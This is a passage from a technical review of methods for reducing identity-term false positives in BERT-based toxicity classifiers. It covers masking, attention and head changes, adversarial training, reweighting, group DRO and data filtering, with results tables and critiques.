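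A more recent method replaces influential words with random ones, without using a list. *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) takes each harmless validation text that the model wrongly flags and finds the word whose removal most affects a classifier's confidence. It replaces that word with a random one and repeats the process until the classifier no longer flags the text. It then adds the altered copies to the training data as harmless examples.

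In tests that included BERT and RoBERTa, this method almost always narrowed the gap in false positive rates between communities of writers, inferred from dialect, without making the classifier worse for any community. The tests did not cover identity terms, for which the method may work less well. If "gay" causes the false positive, the altered copy no longer contains "gay", so the model cannot learn from it that the word occurs in harmless text.

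### Hiding identity terms during pretraining

BERT's ordinary pretraining already hides identity terms some of the time, since it masks 15 per cent of all tokens. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, argues that this makes a model less dependent on them. Let X₁ be the identity term, X₂ its context and Y the label. A pretrained model can estimate how likely each term is in a given context:

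Π = P(X₁ | X₂)

If the context alone determines the label, then:

I(Π; Y) ≥ I(X₁; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The model's guess about which word belongs in the gap gives at least as much information about the label as the word itself, and Chiang proves that learning from the guess need not be slower. A model that learns from the guess is in effect using the context. The theory does not guarantee that a real network will learn this way, and its main assumption, that the context alone determines the label, is false for sentences such as "I really can't stand immigrants". Chiang also derives versions that instead make assumptions about the causal relationships between the word, context and label.

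The experiment used a subset of the Founta tweets, chosen so that every hateful training example contained an identity term. Chiang kept BERT's token vectors but reset all its other layers, pretrained the model again on these tweets, and then fine-tuned it. The table gives results, in per cent, on 602 test tweets with identity terms.

| Identity terms in pretraining | False positive rate | Accuracy |
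|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 46.3 | 74.8 |
| Masked at random, like other tokens | 25.1 | 75.8 |
| The same, with some randomly chosen tokens left unmasked | 25.7 | 75.8 |
| Never masked | 32.5 | 73.7 |
| Replaced with an "unknown" token | 21.7 | 77.3 |

The fairest comparison is between the third and fourth rows, because both have the same average number of masked tokens. Leaving the identity terms visible raised the false positive rate by seven points, more than the spread of about two points between runs would explain. Replacing the terms altogether lowered the rate further. Between the first two rows, the false positive rate fell by 21 points but accuracy rose by only one. Unless few of the 602 tweets were harmless, the pretrained model must also have missed more abuse.

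The result applies to a small pretraining run on a deliberately skewed dataset. It does not show that changing the masking would help standard BERT, which also learns associations from outside the moderation data during pretraining on billions of words.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly replicate either masking experiment. The closest follow-up is Niaouri, Ghilene and colleagues (2025), in *[MASK]ED*, who continued the pretraining of BERT and RoBERTa on text from 13 datasets of abusive language. They scored tokens partly by the same kind of mutual information as Ramponi and Tonelli, and weighted errors on high-scoring tokens more heavily in the pretraining loss. This improved average F1, but they did not separate spurious tokens from authentic ones or measure false positives on identity terms, so the effect on bias is unknown.

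Another part of Niaouri and colleagues' method could make the bias worse. To correct suspected labelling errors, they find the highest-scoring token in a text and give the text the label that token most often appears with. If the token is "Muslim" and most training posts containing "Muslim" are labelled hateful, a harmless post about Muslims would be relabelled as hateful.

### When the model needs to know the group

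Masking works best when the rest of the text is enough to determine the label, which is not the case for asymmetric counterfactuals. "Women belong in the kitchen" repeats a familiar sexist claim, while "Men belong in the kitchen" may be a joke about it. Replacing both words with the same placeholder makes the two training texts identical, so the model cannot classify both correctly if their labels differ. A separate placeholder for each category, such as religion or gender, would not help here because both words name a gender.

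Hiding identity terms only during training does not solve the problem. The deployed model receives text containing words such as "women", but its fine-tuning data had no examples showing which claims are hateful when they are about women.

Masking also depends on the identity list. Ramponi and Tonelli's 40 tokens include "muslim" and "jewish" but no term for Christians, Hindus or disabled people. If hateful posts about an unlisted group are common in the training data, the model can still learn to associate that group's terms with hate.

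BERT splits rare words into fragments, so masking from a list of tokens can also hide parts of words that nobody meant to mask. For example, "homophobia" becomes "homo" and "phobia", and "homo" is on the list, so when a post condemns homophobia, the model receives a placeholder followed by "phobia" in place of the word.

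## Changes inside the network: attention masks, pruning and added modules

Masking a word in the text changes the model's input. A developer can instead change the network by blocking attention to the identity term, switching off the parts that seem responsible for the bias, or adding parts that counteract it.

### How attention masking works

BERT already has an attention mask, which keeps padding from influencing the result. The mask has a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token. Before the softmax, every layer sets the comparison score of any token marked 0 to minus infinity. Since e^−∞ is zero, that token gets no weight. To hide "Muslim", a developer would change its entry from 1 to 0.

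Suppose a token compares itself with four tokens, the first of which is "Muslim", and the scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0:

| | "Muslim" | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Score for "Muslim" lowered by 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| "Muslim" masked | 0 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The other three weights grow by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. The middle row shows a weaker version of masking. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) explains that adding a number b to a token's score multiplies its weight by eᵇ before the softmax rescales the weights to add up to one. In that paper's design, the network learns b from the token's own vector. Masking sets b to minus infinity.

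The mask has to cover every layer. If a two-layer network processes "Two Muslim families run the bakery" with only the second layer masked, "families" might give "Muslim" an attention weight of 0.3 in the first layer. In the second, the classification token cannot attend to "Muslim", but it gives "families" a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the transformations between layers, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of the value for "Muslim" still reaches the classification token. Masking only the first layer also fails, because the classification token then attends to "Muslim" directly in the second. The mask also has to cover every head, because if it covers only eleven of a layer's twelve heads, information about the word can still pass through the twelfth.

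Complete attention masking is close to deleting the word and has the same drawbacks. The position vectors still indicate that a word is missing, because "Two" is at position 1 and "families" is at position 3.

*Gnothi Seauton* (2024) uses attention masks to hide words when explaining a classifier's predictions. It notes that padding or mask tokens can also hide a word but may disrupt the attention mechanism. The method trains a separate model to imitate the classifier on partly hidden inputs. A moderation model would probably also need some training with masked words before it could handle the missing words.

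No published experiment appears to have masked attention to identity terms in a moderation model, so the effect on false positives is unknown. The closest evidence concerns milder changes. Zayed and colleagues examined which tokens received the most attention in toxicity classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments. After they rescaled the attention scores, the top tokens were mostly words relevant to toxicity, whereas gender words received more attention in the untreated model and the one with the entropy penalty.

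### SS-BERT: an extra token with a switch

In *SS-BERT*, Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) used the attention mask differently, to give the model extra information only when a comment contains an identity term. They had noticed that, among the comments with identity terms that BERT flagged, those it flagged wrongly tended to be more factual than those it flagged rightly. They measured this with TextBlob, a software library that rates text from 0 (objective) to 1 (subjective). "Men and women are segregated in mosques", a false positive, gets 0, while a sexist tweet calling women's tennis boring gets 0.75. The pattern held on all four of their datasets, but not for comments without identity terms.

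Their method works as follows:

1. Rate the comment's subjectivity with TextBlob.
2. Add an extra token at the end, with a vector whose 768 entries all equal the rating.
3. Search the comment for the 25 terms on Kennedy and colleagues' Gab list.
4. If it contains one, set the extra token's mask entry to 1, so that the other tokens can attend to it. Otherwise set it to 0.

The table gives averages over ten training runs. F1 is in per cent, and the errors are counts on the test set.

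| Dataset | F1, BERT | F1, SS-BERT | False positives, BERT / SS-BERT | Missed toxic comments, BERT / SS-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront | 58.1 | 59.5 | 34 / 34 | 57 / 55 |
| Racist and sexist tweets | 77.8 | 78.0 | 149 / 146 | 117 / 117 |
| Founta tweets | 76.4 | 76.8 | 227 / 214 | 78 / 81 |
| Wikipedia comments | 76.8 | 76.9 | 750 / 738 | 168 / 170 |

F1 rose in every case, but given the spread between runs, any one of the gains could be chance. The error counts cover all comments, and only 4 per cent of the Founta tweets contain a listed term, so it is unclear how many of the 13 avoided false positives involved one. The same change to RoBERTa also raised F1 on all four datasets, by at most 1.3 per cent. Adding Kennedy and colleagues' importance penalty to SS-BERT lowered its F1 on every dataset.

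A version with the extra token always switched on beat BERT only on Stormfront. Zhao and colleagues conclude that subjectivity helps only in combination with identity terms. But they did not test a token that signals an identity term without containing a rating, so the signal alone might explain the gain. The program has to insert the new vector after BERT normalises each token's starting vector, because normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which would erase a rating that is the same in all 768 of them.

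Subjectivity is also an imperfect guide to abuse. TextBlob gave a subjectivity score of 0.9 to a comment whose writer hoped that an attack would not cause hatred of Muslims, and SS-BERT flagged it. A comment saying it was no wonder a race achieved nothing scored 0, and SS-BERT missed it. Personal statements are a particular worry because they express feelings. A model that associates subjectivity with abuse could penalise someone for writing that they are proud to be gay, which is the kind of harmless comment the remedy should protect.

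### Switching off attention heads and weights

An attention mask hides one token from the network. A head mask, by contrast, switches off one head for every token. *Bias A-head?* (2023) gives the formula, in which each head's output has a multiplier m:

MultiHead = Concat(m₁ · head₁, …, m₁₂ · head₁₂) W

Here Concat joins the outputs end to end, and W is the matrix that combines them. A head works normally when m = 1 and contributes nothing when m = 0. The change needs no retraining, but the developer has to decide which of BERT-base's 144 heads to switch off. A head that responds to identity terms may also be useful for other purposes. *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023), which studies text-generation models, therefore removes heads that harm fairness unless they are essential for language modelling.

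Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, tried a more selective repair on pretrained models, including BERT. The method starts from sentence pairs that differ only in "he" and "she", and ranks the heads by how sensitive the model's loss on these words is to each head's attention weights. For each of the top 20 heads, it then records how the output changes between the two sentences, over up to 400 pairs, and finds the four directions in which it changes most. When the model runs, the method subtracts the part of the head's output x that lies along those directions:

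x′ = x − VᵀVx

The rows of V are the four directions. If a head's output were (3, 1) and the only bias direction were (1, 0), the corrected output would be (0, 1). In BERT-base each head produces 64 numbers, so removing four directions keeps most of what the head contributes.

The bias gap below is the average difference, in percentage points, between the model's confidence in the two pronouns. The prediction error measures how badly the model predicts hidden words in ordinary text. Lower is better for both.

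| | Bias gap, BERT | Prediction error, BERT | Bias gap, DistilBERT | Prediction error, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 46.0 | 12.1 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| 20 heads switched off | 20.7 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 25.2 |
| Four directions removed from 20 heads | 19.1 | 12.0 | 2.5 | 14.5 |

Switching off whole heads did far more damage to DistilBERT, probably because it has only 72. Removing directions avoided most of that damage. However, Jahan used the same sentence pairs to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the gap. On a separate test of stereotypes, BERT's preference for the stereotyped sentence rose slightly after the repair, from 54.8 to 55.8 per cent, where 50 means no preference. Jahan did not test a moderation classifier.

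*BiasWipe* (2024), by Mamta, Chigrupaatii and Ekbal, removes individual weights from toxicity classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT models. It identifies the weights responsible for unintended bias using Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the parts that contributed to it. The researchers report that removing these weights made the classifiers fairer without retraining or loss of their original performance.

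Such a repair may not extend far to other groups or contexts. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) found that pruning worked best when tailored to one context, and that more general pruning brought only partial improvement. Pruning neurons reduced bias more than pruning heads in every comparison, but no universal "bias neuron" accounted for all the unequal outcomes.

### Can a head be blamed for bias?

A more basic question is whether the scores used to choose heads measure bias at all. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, tested this on the chat models Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method tested uses questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and as fair if it declines to choose. The method then switches off the heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones.

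The scores did not simply reflect the length of the answers, although on Qwen they had a correlation of −0.95 with scores calculated from length alone, presumably because picking a group takes fewer words than declining. Alam tested this by asking the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. Among the brief answers, length explained only 1 per cent of the variation.

Among those brief answers, the scores did correlate with the fairness label. But in 59 of 60 cases, an answer was labelled unfair if it named a protected group and fair if it did not, partly because the labelling rule required an unfair answer to name a group. The data therefore cannot show whether the heads respond to bias or only to the name of a group. The choice of prompt explained more of the variation (64 per cent) than either length or the label.

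Switching off attention heads did not make the models fairer for any of the sets that Alam tested. In one case the rate of unfair answers appeared to fall by 12.7 percentage points, but 31 per cent of the answers had become impossible to classify. Switching off the heads that scored highly on fair answers reliably made the models stop declining to choose, which shows that the experiment could detect an effect.

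These were chat models, so the numbers are weak evidence about BERT classifiers, but Alam argues that the problem also affects methods based on word swaps, including Jahan's. When two sentences differ only in whether they say "gay" or "straight", a head that reacts to the swap might encode a prejudice or might only register which group the sentence is about. A moderation model needs heads that register the group to recognise hate speech. The warning about damaged models also applies to classifiers, because one that no longer flags anything has no false positives for any group.

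### Teaching the network to predict the identity

Other methods add an output to the classifier that predicts which groups a comment mentions. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, trained a network on 1.8 million Civil Comments to predict toxicity and nine identities at once. The network was a bidirectional LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word in both directions. All the layers except the final outputs were shared between the tasks, in the hope that the network would learn to keep identity and toxicity apart. The loss was:

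L = Σ β [ α J(toxicity) + (1 − α) Σₖ J(identity k) ]

J is the classification loss for each task, and α, set to 0.6, balances the toxicity task against the identity tasks. The weight β is normally 1, but 3 for harmless comments that mention a group.

Adding identity prediction as an extra task raised F1 from 66 to 71 per cent, compared with the same kind of network without it. An average of the subgroup AUCs that gives more weight to the worst-scoring groups rose from 0.932 to 0.941. For gay, black, Muslim and Jewish people, BPSN AUC rose by about 5 to 7 per cent, which suggests fewer false positives. Predicting five kinds of toxicity instead of the identities brought no such gain.

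The triple weight makes these results hard to interpret. In the invented dataset from the first section, it would make the 20 harmless comments with "gay" count as 60, which would lower the abusive share from 60 to 33 per cent. This change alone could reduce false positives. Vaidya and colleagues did not train a model with the weight but without the identity task, so the benefit of the extra task remains uncertain.

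### Teaching the network to forget the identity

Adversarial training uses the same extra output for the opposite purpose. The added classifier learns to predict the identity from the network's vectors, while the rest of the network learns to make this prediction harder. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, applied this to BERT-base at three levels. For "I hate Muslims", one classifier predicts that the text mentions a group, another that the group is religious, and a third that it is Muslims. A fourth predicts toxicity. Training updates BERT's weights θ as follows:

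θ ← θ − η (∂J_tox/∂θ − λ₁ ∂J_mention/∂θ − λ₂ ∂J_category/∂θ − λ₃ ∂J_identity/∂θ)

Each J is the loss of one classifier, ∂J/∂θ is its gradient, and η is the learning rate. A positive λ reverses the gradient, so BERT moves in the direction that makes the prediction worse, while a negative λ makes BERT learn the task as usual. Suppose that identity is the only task used besides toxicity, and that for one weight the toxicity gradient is 0.4 and the identity gradient is 0.6. With λ₃ = 0.5, the combined gradient is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the weight moves a quarter as far as it would for toxicity alone. With λ₃ = 1, the combined gradient is −0.2, so the weight moves in the opposite direction.

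In one version, BERT learns whether a comment mentions any group but unlearns which category and which specific identity it mentions. The aim is similar to that of replacing all identity terms with a single placeholder, but the words stay in the text. The researchers trained on 100,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. For the last column, they removed all comments about religion from the training data and then tested on such comments. All figures are F1 scores in per cent.

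| Model | Toxicity | Prediction of 24 identities | Toxicity, unseen religions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 64 | 7 | 57 |
| Identity-related words masked | 55 | 3 | 53 |
| Specific identity unlearned | 63 | 5 | 59 |
| Any mention of a group unlearned | 63 | – | 57 |
| Mention learned, category and identity unlearned | 64 | 8 | 58 |

Adversarial training hardly affected toxicity detection, whereas masking lowered it by nine points. However, the masking was cruder than Ramponi and Tonelli's, because the program hid all 751 words strongly associated with an identity label, including "world" and "Europe", without anyone checking the list by hand.

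The gains on unseen religions are only one or two points and could be due to chance, since Schäfer and colleagues trained each model once. On datasets from other sources, the adversarial models did about as well as plain BERT. It is also unclear how much identity information the training removed. The version in the last row predicted identities no worse than plain BERT, because learning to detect any mention of a group restored some of it. Even a low score on predicting identities would not prove that the information was gone, since the added classifiers are single linear layers and a more complex classifier might still recover it.

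Individual examples are more encouraging. Plain BERT flagged the harmless comment "And I bet Donnie has a black friend, too", while the version in the last row did not. But F1 on toxicity does not show how often such corrections occur, and the main results do not include false positive rates for each group.

The study also trained BERT to predict all three identity levels alongside toxicity, without reversed gradients, and its toxicity F1 stayed at 64. The five-point gain in the older multi-task network may therefore have come from the triple weight, or from weaknesses that BERT does not share.

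### A small gate on a frozen model

The methods above that add a token or a classifier require a full round of fine-tuning. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) first build a classifier whose decision depends on a limited set of internal variables, then adjust only the influence of those variables. They use ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. Small added modules convert the token vectors at several layers into "concepts", numbers that the network learns during training without human labels. The logit is a weighted sum of these concepts.

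To reduce bias, the researchers freeze the whole classifier and train one multiplier g for each concept and label, plus a small correction Δb to the constant term b:

logit = Σ c · w · g + b + Δb

If a concept has the value c = 2 and the weight w = 0.8, it adds 1.6 to the logit. With g = 0.25 it adds only 0.4. The multipliers start close to 1, and training adjusts them to preserve the original predictions while reducing identity-related false positives and the effect of swapping identity terms. Nobody has to decide which concepts represent identities, but the training needs identity-swapped texts. These are the results on Civil Comments, averaged over five seeds:

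| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F1, toxicity | 0.708 | 0.698 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.895 | 0.892 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.970 | 0.951 |
| Average change in logit after an identity swap | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.279 | 0.315 |

The model became much less sensitive to swaps. BPSN AUC rose, but BNSP AUC fell and subgroup AUC barely changed. This suggests that the gate mostly lowered the scores of all comments that mention a group, without helping the model tell abusive ones from harmless ones. A platform would get fewer false positives but miss more abuse against the same groups.

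The concept modules themselves slightly reduce F1, which was 0.716 for an ordinary fine-tuned ModernBERT. Ranjbar and colleagues present the gate as a way to control a finished model and do not claim to have eliminated bias. They did not train a similar gate on the ordinary model, so it is unclear whether this control requires the concepts.

### What each method requires

| Method | Identity information | Training | Effect on abuse detection |
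|---|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | Identity list, whenever the model runs | Probably some fine-tuning with masked words | Not tested |
| SS-BERT | Identity list, in training and use | Full fine-tuning | F1 up by 0.1 to 1.4 points |
| Removing directions from heads | Swapped pairs, to find the directions | None | Not tested in moderation |
| Multi-task training | Identity labels, in training | Full training | F1 up by 5 points in an LSTM, partly confounded |
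| Adversarial training | Identity labels, in training | Full fine-tuning | F1 almost unchanged |
| Concept gate | Swapped texts, to train the gate | Gate only, once the concept model exists | F1 down by 1 point, more missed abuse about groups |

A model that checks new comments against a list of identity terms misses any term not on the list. SS-BERT's list lacks "Asian", "Irish" and "Chinese", for example, so its extra token stays off when a comment mentions only these groups. Identity labels avoid this problem but are expensive. Only 405,130 of the 1.8 million Civil Comments had them, so Vaidya and colleagues had to fill in the rest with another model's predictions.

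## Reweighting and filtering the training data

A developer can also change how much each training example counts, without altering the texts or the network. A weight of 3 multiplies an example's loss by 3, which has roughly the same effect as including the example three times. A weight of zero removes the example from training. Vaidya and colleagues used a simple version of this in their multi-task network, giving triple weight to harmless comments that mention a group.

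### Weights based on group size

A common scheme sorts the comments into groups by identity and label, such as "abusive comments about gay people", and makes every group count equally:

w = N / (G · n)

N is the number of training comments, G is the number of groups, and n is the size of the group that the comment belongs to. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, use a different weight. If y is the comment's label and z the identity it mentions, then:

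w = P(y) / P(y | z)

The table applies both formulas to the invented dataset from the first section.

| Group | Comments | N / (G · n) | Total weight | P(y) / P(y given z) | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gay", abusive | 30 | 83.3 | 2,500 | 0.17 | 5 |
| "Gay", harmless | 20 | 125 | 2,500 | 2.25 | 45 |
| Other, abusive | 970 | 2.58 | 2,500 | 1.03 | 995 |
| Other, harmless | 8,980 | 0.28 | 2,500 | 1.00 | 8,955 |

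Both schemes remove the association between "gay" and abuse. The first also makes abuse look far more common than it is, because it raises abusive comments' share of the total weight from 10 to 50 per cent. A classifier with no information about a comment would give it a 0.5 probability of being abusive, so the platform would need a higher threshold. Zhang and colleagues' weights keep the share at 10 per cent.

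Very large weights let a few comments dominate training, so developers often cap them. In the first scheme, a cap of 50 would apply to both "gay" groups and reduce their total weights to 1,500 and 1,000, so abusive comments would again make up 60 per cent of the weight. The word would then add 0.4 to the logit, much less than the original 2.6. Under either scheme, the training set still contains only 20 harmless comments with "gay", whatever their weights.

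Zhang and colleagues justify their formula by treating the biased dataset as a distorted sample from an unbiased distribution, in which identity and label are independent. They prove that the weighted loss equals, on average, the ordinary loss on that distribution. The proof assumes that a comment's chance of entering the dataset depends only on its label and the identity it mentions. Real datasets don't meet this condition, since posts from a hostile forum also differ from other posts in topic and style.

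Their experiments used older networks than BERT. With Dixon and colleagues' convolutional network, trained on Wikipedia comments, the weights reduced the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate on template sentences from about 15 to 10 percentage points. Dixon's added Wikipedia text had reduced it to 11, so the weights did slightly better without new data. AUC on ordinary comments fell from 0.960 to 0.956. For an LSTM trained on Civil Comments, the false positive rate on the templates fell from 3.5 to 0.1 per cent. AUC fell further on a small set of sexist tweets, from 0.920 to 0.897, whereas swapping gender words gave 0.911.

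An early test of reweighting on BERT dealt with dialect instead of identity terms. In *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020) weighted training examples to weaken the link between short word sequences and labels. They report that this significantly reduced their classifiers' tendency to flag tweets in African American English more often than tweets in standard American English.

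### Shifting weight to the worst-performing group

A small group may be easy to classify and a large one hard, so group size is only a rough guide to where a model needs more training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the loss instead. It aims to make the highest loss of any group as low as possible. After each batch of examples, the training program updates the weight q of every group g from its loss L, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

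q_g ← q_g · exp(η L_g)

The constant η sets how fast the group weights change. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.1 and 0.6, then with η = 0.001 the second group has 62 per cent of the weight after 1,000 batches and over 99 per cent after 10,000.

Researchers usually judge such methods by worst-group accuracy. On Civil Comments, this is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, one of toxic and one of non-toxic comments for each of eight identities. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that group DRO raised it from 58.6 to 69.0 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 92.1 to 89.9 per cent. Higher worst-group accuracy does not necessarily mean fewer false positives, because the worst group may be one of toxic comments, where the errors are false negatives.

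### Better ranking, worse calibration

Surana examined how these methods affect the scores themselves by fine-tuning DistilBERT on 160,000 Civil Comments in three ways: without a remedy, with weights based on group size (capped at 50), and with group DRO. The results below are for the 276 test comments that mention white people. The background is all comments that mention no group, and the calibration gap is the group's expected calibration error minus the background's.

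| Measure | No remedy | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration gap | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Calibration error, background | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Error rate at a threshold of 0.5, above background | 19.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.5 points |
| Harmless comments scored above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
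| Harmless comments scored above 0.99 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

Both methods raised BPSN AUC for all eight identities in the study. Both also lowered BNSP AUC for the four identities with enough toxic comments to measure it, and left subgroup AUC about the same. So comments about these groups moved down the ranking relative to other comments, but the model did not get better at separating the toxic ones from the harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the error rate for comments about white people stayed about 20 points above the background.

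Reweighting made the scores more extreme. The average score of harmless comments about white people fell from 0.21 to 0.13, but the scores of a minority of these comments rose close to 1. Overfitting is one possible reason. When a few hundred comments carry very large weights, a model can lower its loss by memorising them, and models that memorise their training data tend to be overconfident on new text.

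Group DRO nearly closed the calibration gap, but only by making the background scores almost as unreliable as those for the other groups. The method may also not have worked as intended here. The background still had 83 per cent of the group weight, although it is the easiest part of the data. With batches of 16, a comment about black people would appear in only about one batch in nine, so the weights of small groups may have had few chances to increase. These results are therefore weaker evidence against group DRO than against reweighting.

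### Automatic removal and human review

Many platforms automatically delete comments with very high scores. With a threshold of 0.99, the untreated model would have deleted no harmless comments about white people, Muslims or gay people. The reweighted model would have deleted 2.5 to 4.3 per cent of them, and the group DRO model 1.5 to 3.3 per cent. The score of one of these comments, "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks", rose from 0.68 to 0.99 with reweighting and to 0.98 with group DRO.

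These percentages are based on small numbers of comments. For white people, 3.8 per cent is seven comments out of roughly 180. Surana also does not report how many toxic comments scored above 0.99. The untreated model may have scored very few comments of any kind that high. If so, a platform using it would choose a lower threshold and delete some harmless comments too. Platforms should recheck a threshold chosen for one model before using it with a retrained one.

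Platforms can also send the comments that the model is least sure about to human reviewers. Surana measured confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of toxicity. When reviewers took the least certain 10 per cent of comments, the untreated model's error rate on the rest fell from 5.4 to 2.4 per cent. When they took 30 per cent, it fell to 0.75 per cent. The reweighted model's error rate fell more slowly. With group DRO, the error rate rose as more comments went to reviewers, so the model's confidence no longer indicated whether it was right.

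Even for the untreated model, human review helped some groups much less than others. With 30 per cent of comments under review, the extra error disappeared for comments about women and men but was still 11 points for comments about white people. The model was confidently wrong about these comments, so they never reached a reviewer. This is a particular problem for reweighting, which produces more of these confident errors.

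Surana also tried to correct the untreated model's errors by setting a separate threshold for each identity. This reduced the error gap for white people by only 0.2 points and increased it for Muslims by 1.9 points. Changing the threshold cannot separate a harmless comment from toxic ones if the model scores it as high as most of them.

### Filtering out easy examples

Filtering needs no identity labels. It relies on the idea that an example is often easy to classify because a single word gives the label away. Removing such examples should force the model to learn from the rest of the text.

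Zhou and colleagues tested two filters on the Founta tweets. AFLite trains many simple linear classifiers on different parts of the data, removes the held-out examples that most of them classify correctly, and repeats this until the dataset is small enough. The other filter, data maps, uses the main model's own training history. After each pass through the data, the program records the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

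- An example with probabilities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 is easy.
- One with 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10 is hard.
- One with 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 is ambiguous, because the model keeps changing its prediction.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on a third of the training tweets each time, keeping the share of toxic tweets unchanged. They also trained on a random third to check whether any effect came simply from having less data.

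### A discarded model that absorbs the shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues also tested an ensemble method that Clark and colleagues had introduced in 2019. It trains two models together. A simple classifier receives only the counts of certain trigger words, while RoBERTa receives the whole text. With two labels, the formula for combining them amounts to adding their logits:

z_combined = z_RoBERTa + g(x) · z_simple

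The ensemble learns a factor g(x) that sets how much weight the simple classifier gets on text x. An extra term in the loss discourages the ensemble from ignoring that classifier. After training, the developer discards the simple classifier and uses RoBERTa alone.

Suppose the simple classifier gives every tweet with a certain swear word a 0.9 probability of being toxic, which is a logit of 2.2, and g(x) is 1. If the tweet is toxic and RoBERTa gives it a logit of 0, the combined prediction is still 0.9 and the loss is 0.11, so learning the swear word itself would reduce the loss very little. If the tweet is harmless, the same logit gives a loss of 2.3, and RoBERTa can reduce that loss only by finding evidence of harmlessness elsewhere in the text.

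One ensemble used a simple classifier that counted swear words, and the other used one that counted all trigger words, including slurs and identity terms. An ensemble for identity terms alone was not practical because a classifier that used only these words was 63 per cent accurate, no better than labelling every tweet harmless. Only about 4 per cent of the training tweets contain an identity term. The method needs a shortcut that works often enough for a simple model to learn it, but identity terms can cause serious bias even when they are rare.

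### Which examples reduced false positives

The table gives averages over three training runs. The second column shows the correlation between descriptive identity terms and the toxic label in the training data, and the other columns are percentages.

| Training | Correlation | False positive rate, tweets with identity terms | F1, tweets with identity terms | F1, all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
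| All data | 0.04 | 10.2 | 89.8 | 92.3 |
| Random third | 0.03 | 9.3 | 89.5 | 92.2 |
| AFLite | 0.04 | 11.3 | 90.2 | 91.9 |
| Ambiguous examples | 0.01 | 7.4 | 89.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard examples | 0.01 | 6.3 | 89.5 | 92.6 |
| Easy examples | 0.08 | 5.9 | 86.8 | 91.9 |
| Ensemble, all trigger words | – | 11.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| Ensemble, swear words | – | 14.0 | 87.0 | 85.6 |

Training on hard examples lowered the false positive rate by four points and slightly raised F1 on all tweets. Training on a random third of the data barely changed the rate, so the choice of examples must explain most of the improvement. But the published rates are consistent with a test set of only 293 harmless tweets containing identity terms, of which the model trained on hard examples flagged about 18 and the ordinary model about 30. The F1 scores imply that it also missed roughly 11 more of the 309 toxic ones than the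 ordinary model did. Raising the ordinary model's threshold might have had much the same effect on these tweets.

Training on the easy examples gave the lowest false positive rate, although identity terms were most strongly associated with toxicity in that subset. The model trained on them also missed more toxic tweets with identity terms than any other. A weaker correlation in the data therefore does not guarantee a fairer model. How well filtering works may also depend on the dataset, since Ramponi and Tonelli's models trained on the most ambiguous third had slightly more false positives on average.

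Neither ensemble reduced false positives on identity terms, though both did on swear words. Most of their loss of F1 came from discarding the simple classifier. When the researchers kept it, accuracy was 94 per cent, about the same as for ordinary RoBERTa. Unlike the filtered models, the ensembles detected toxicity better than ordinary RoBERTa, though still poorly, on 3,000 handwritten sentences whose toxic examples contain almost no swear words.

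### Correcting the labels

Zhou and colleagues conclude that researchers should put more effort into label quality. They found many apparent annotation errors in the test tweets. One tweet urged people to attack fundamentalists of all faiths instead of condemning 1.5 billion people. It was labelled toxic, and the model trained on easy examples also classified it as toxic. Weighting or filtering the training data cannot correct a toxic label on a harmless comment about Muslims.

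Some methods amplify the effect of label errors, because a wrongly labelled example often has a high loss. Group DRO then gives that example's group more weight, and a filter that keeps hard examples is likely to retain it. Jo and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on photographs of birds. When they flipped 30 per cent of the training labels at random, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6 to 52.2 per cent. Their own method gives more weight to training examples that resemble a small, correctly labelled reference set from the under-represented groups, without using the loss. Its worst-group accuracy fell only from 90.9 to 85.3 per cent. On Civil Comments, without added label errors, it reached 71.0 per cent, two percentage points above group DRO.

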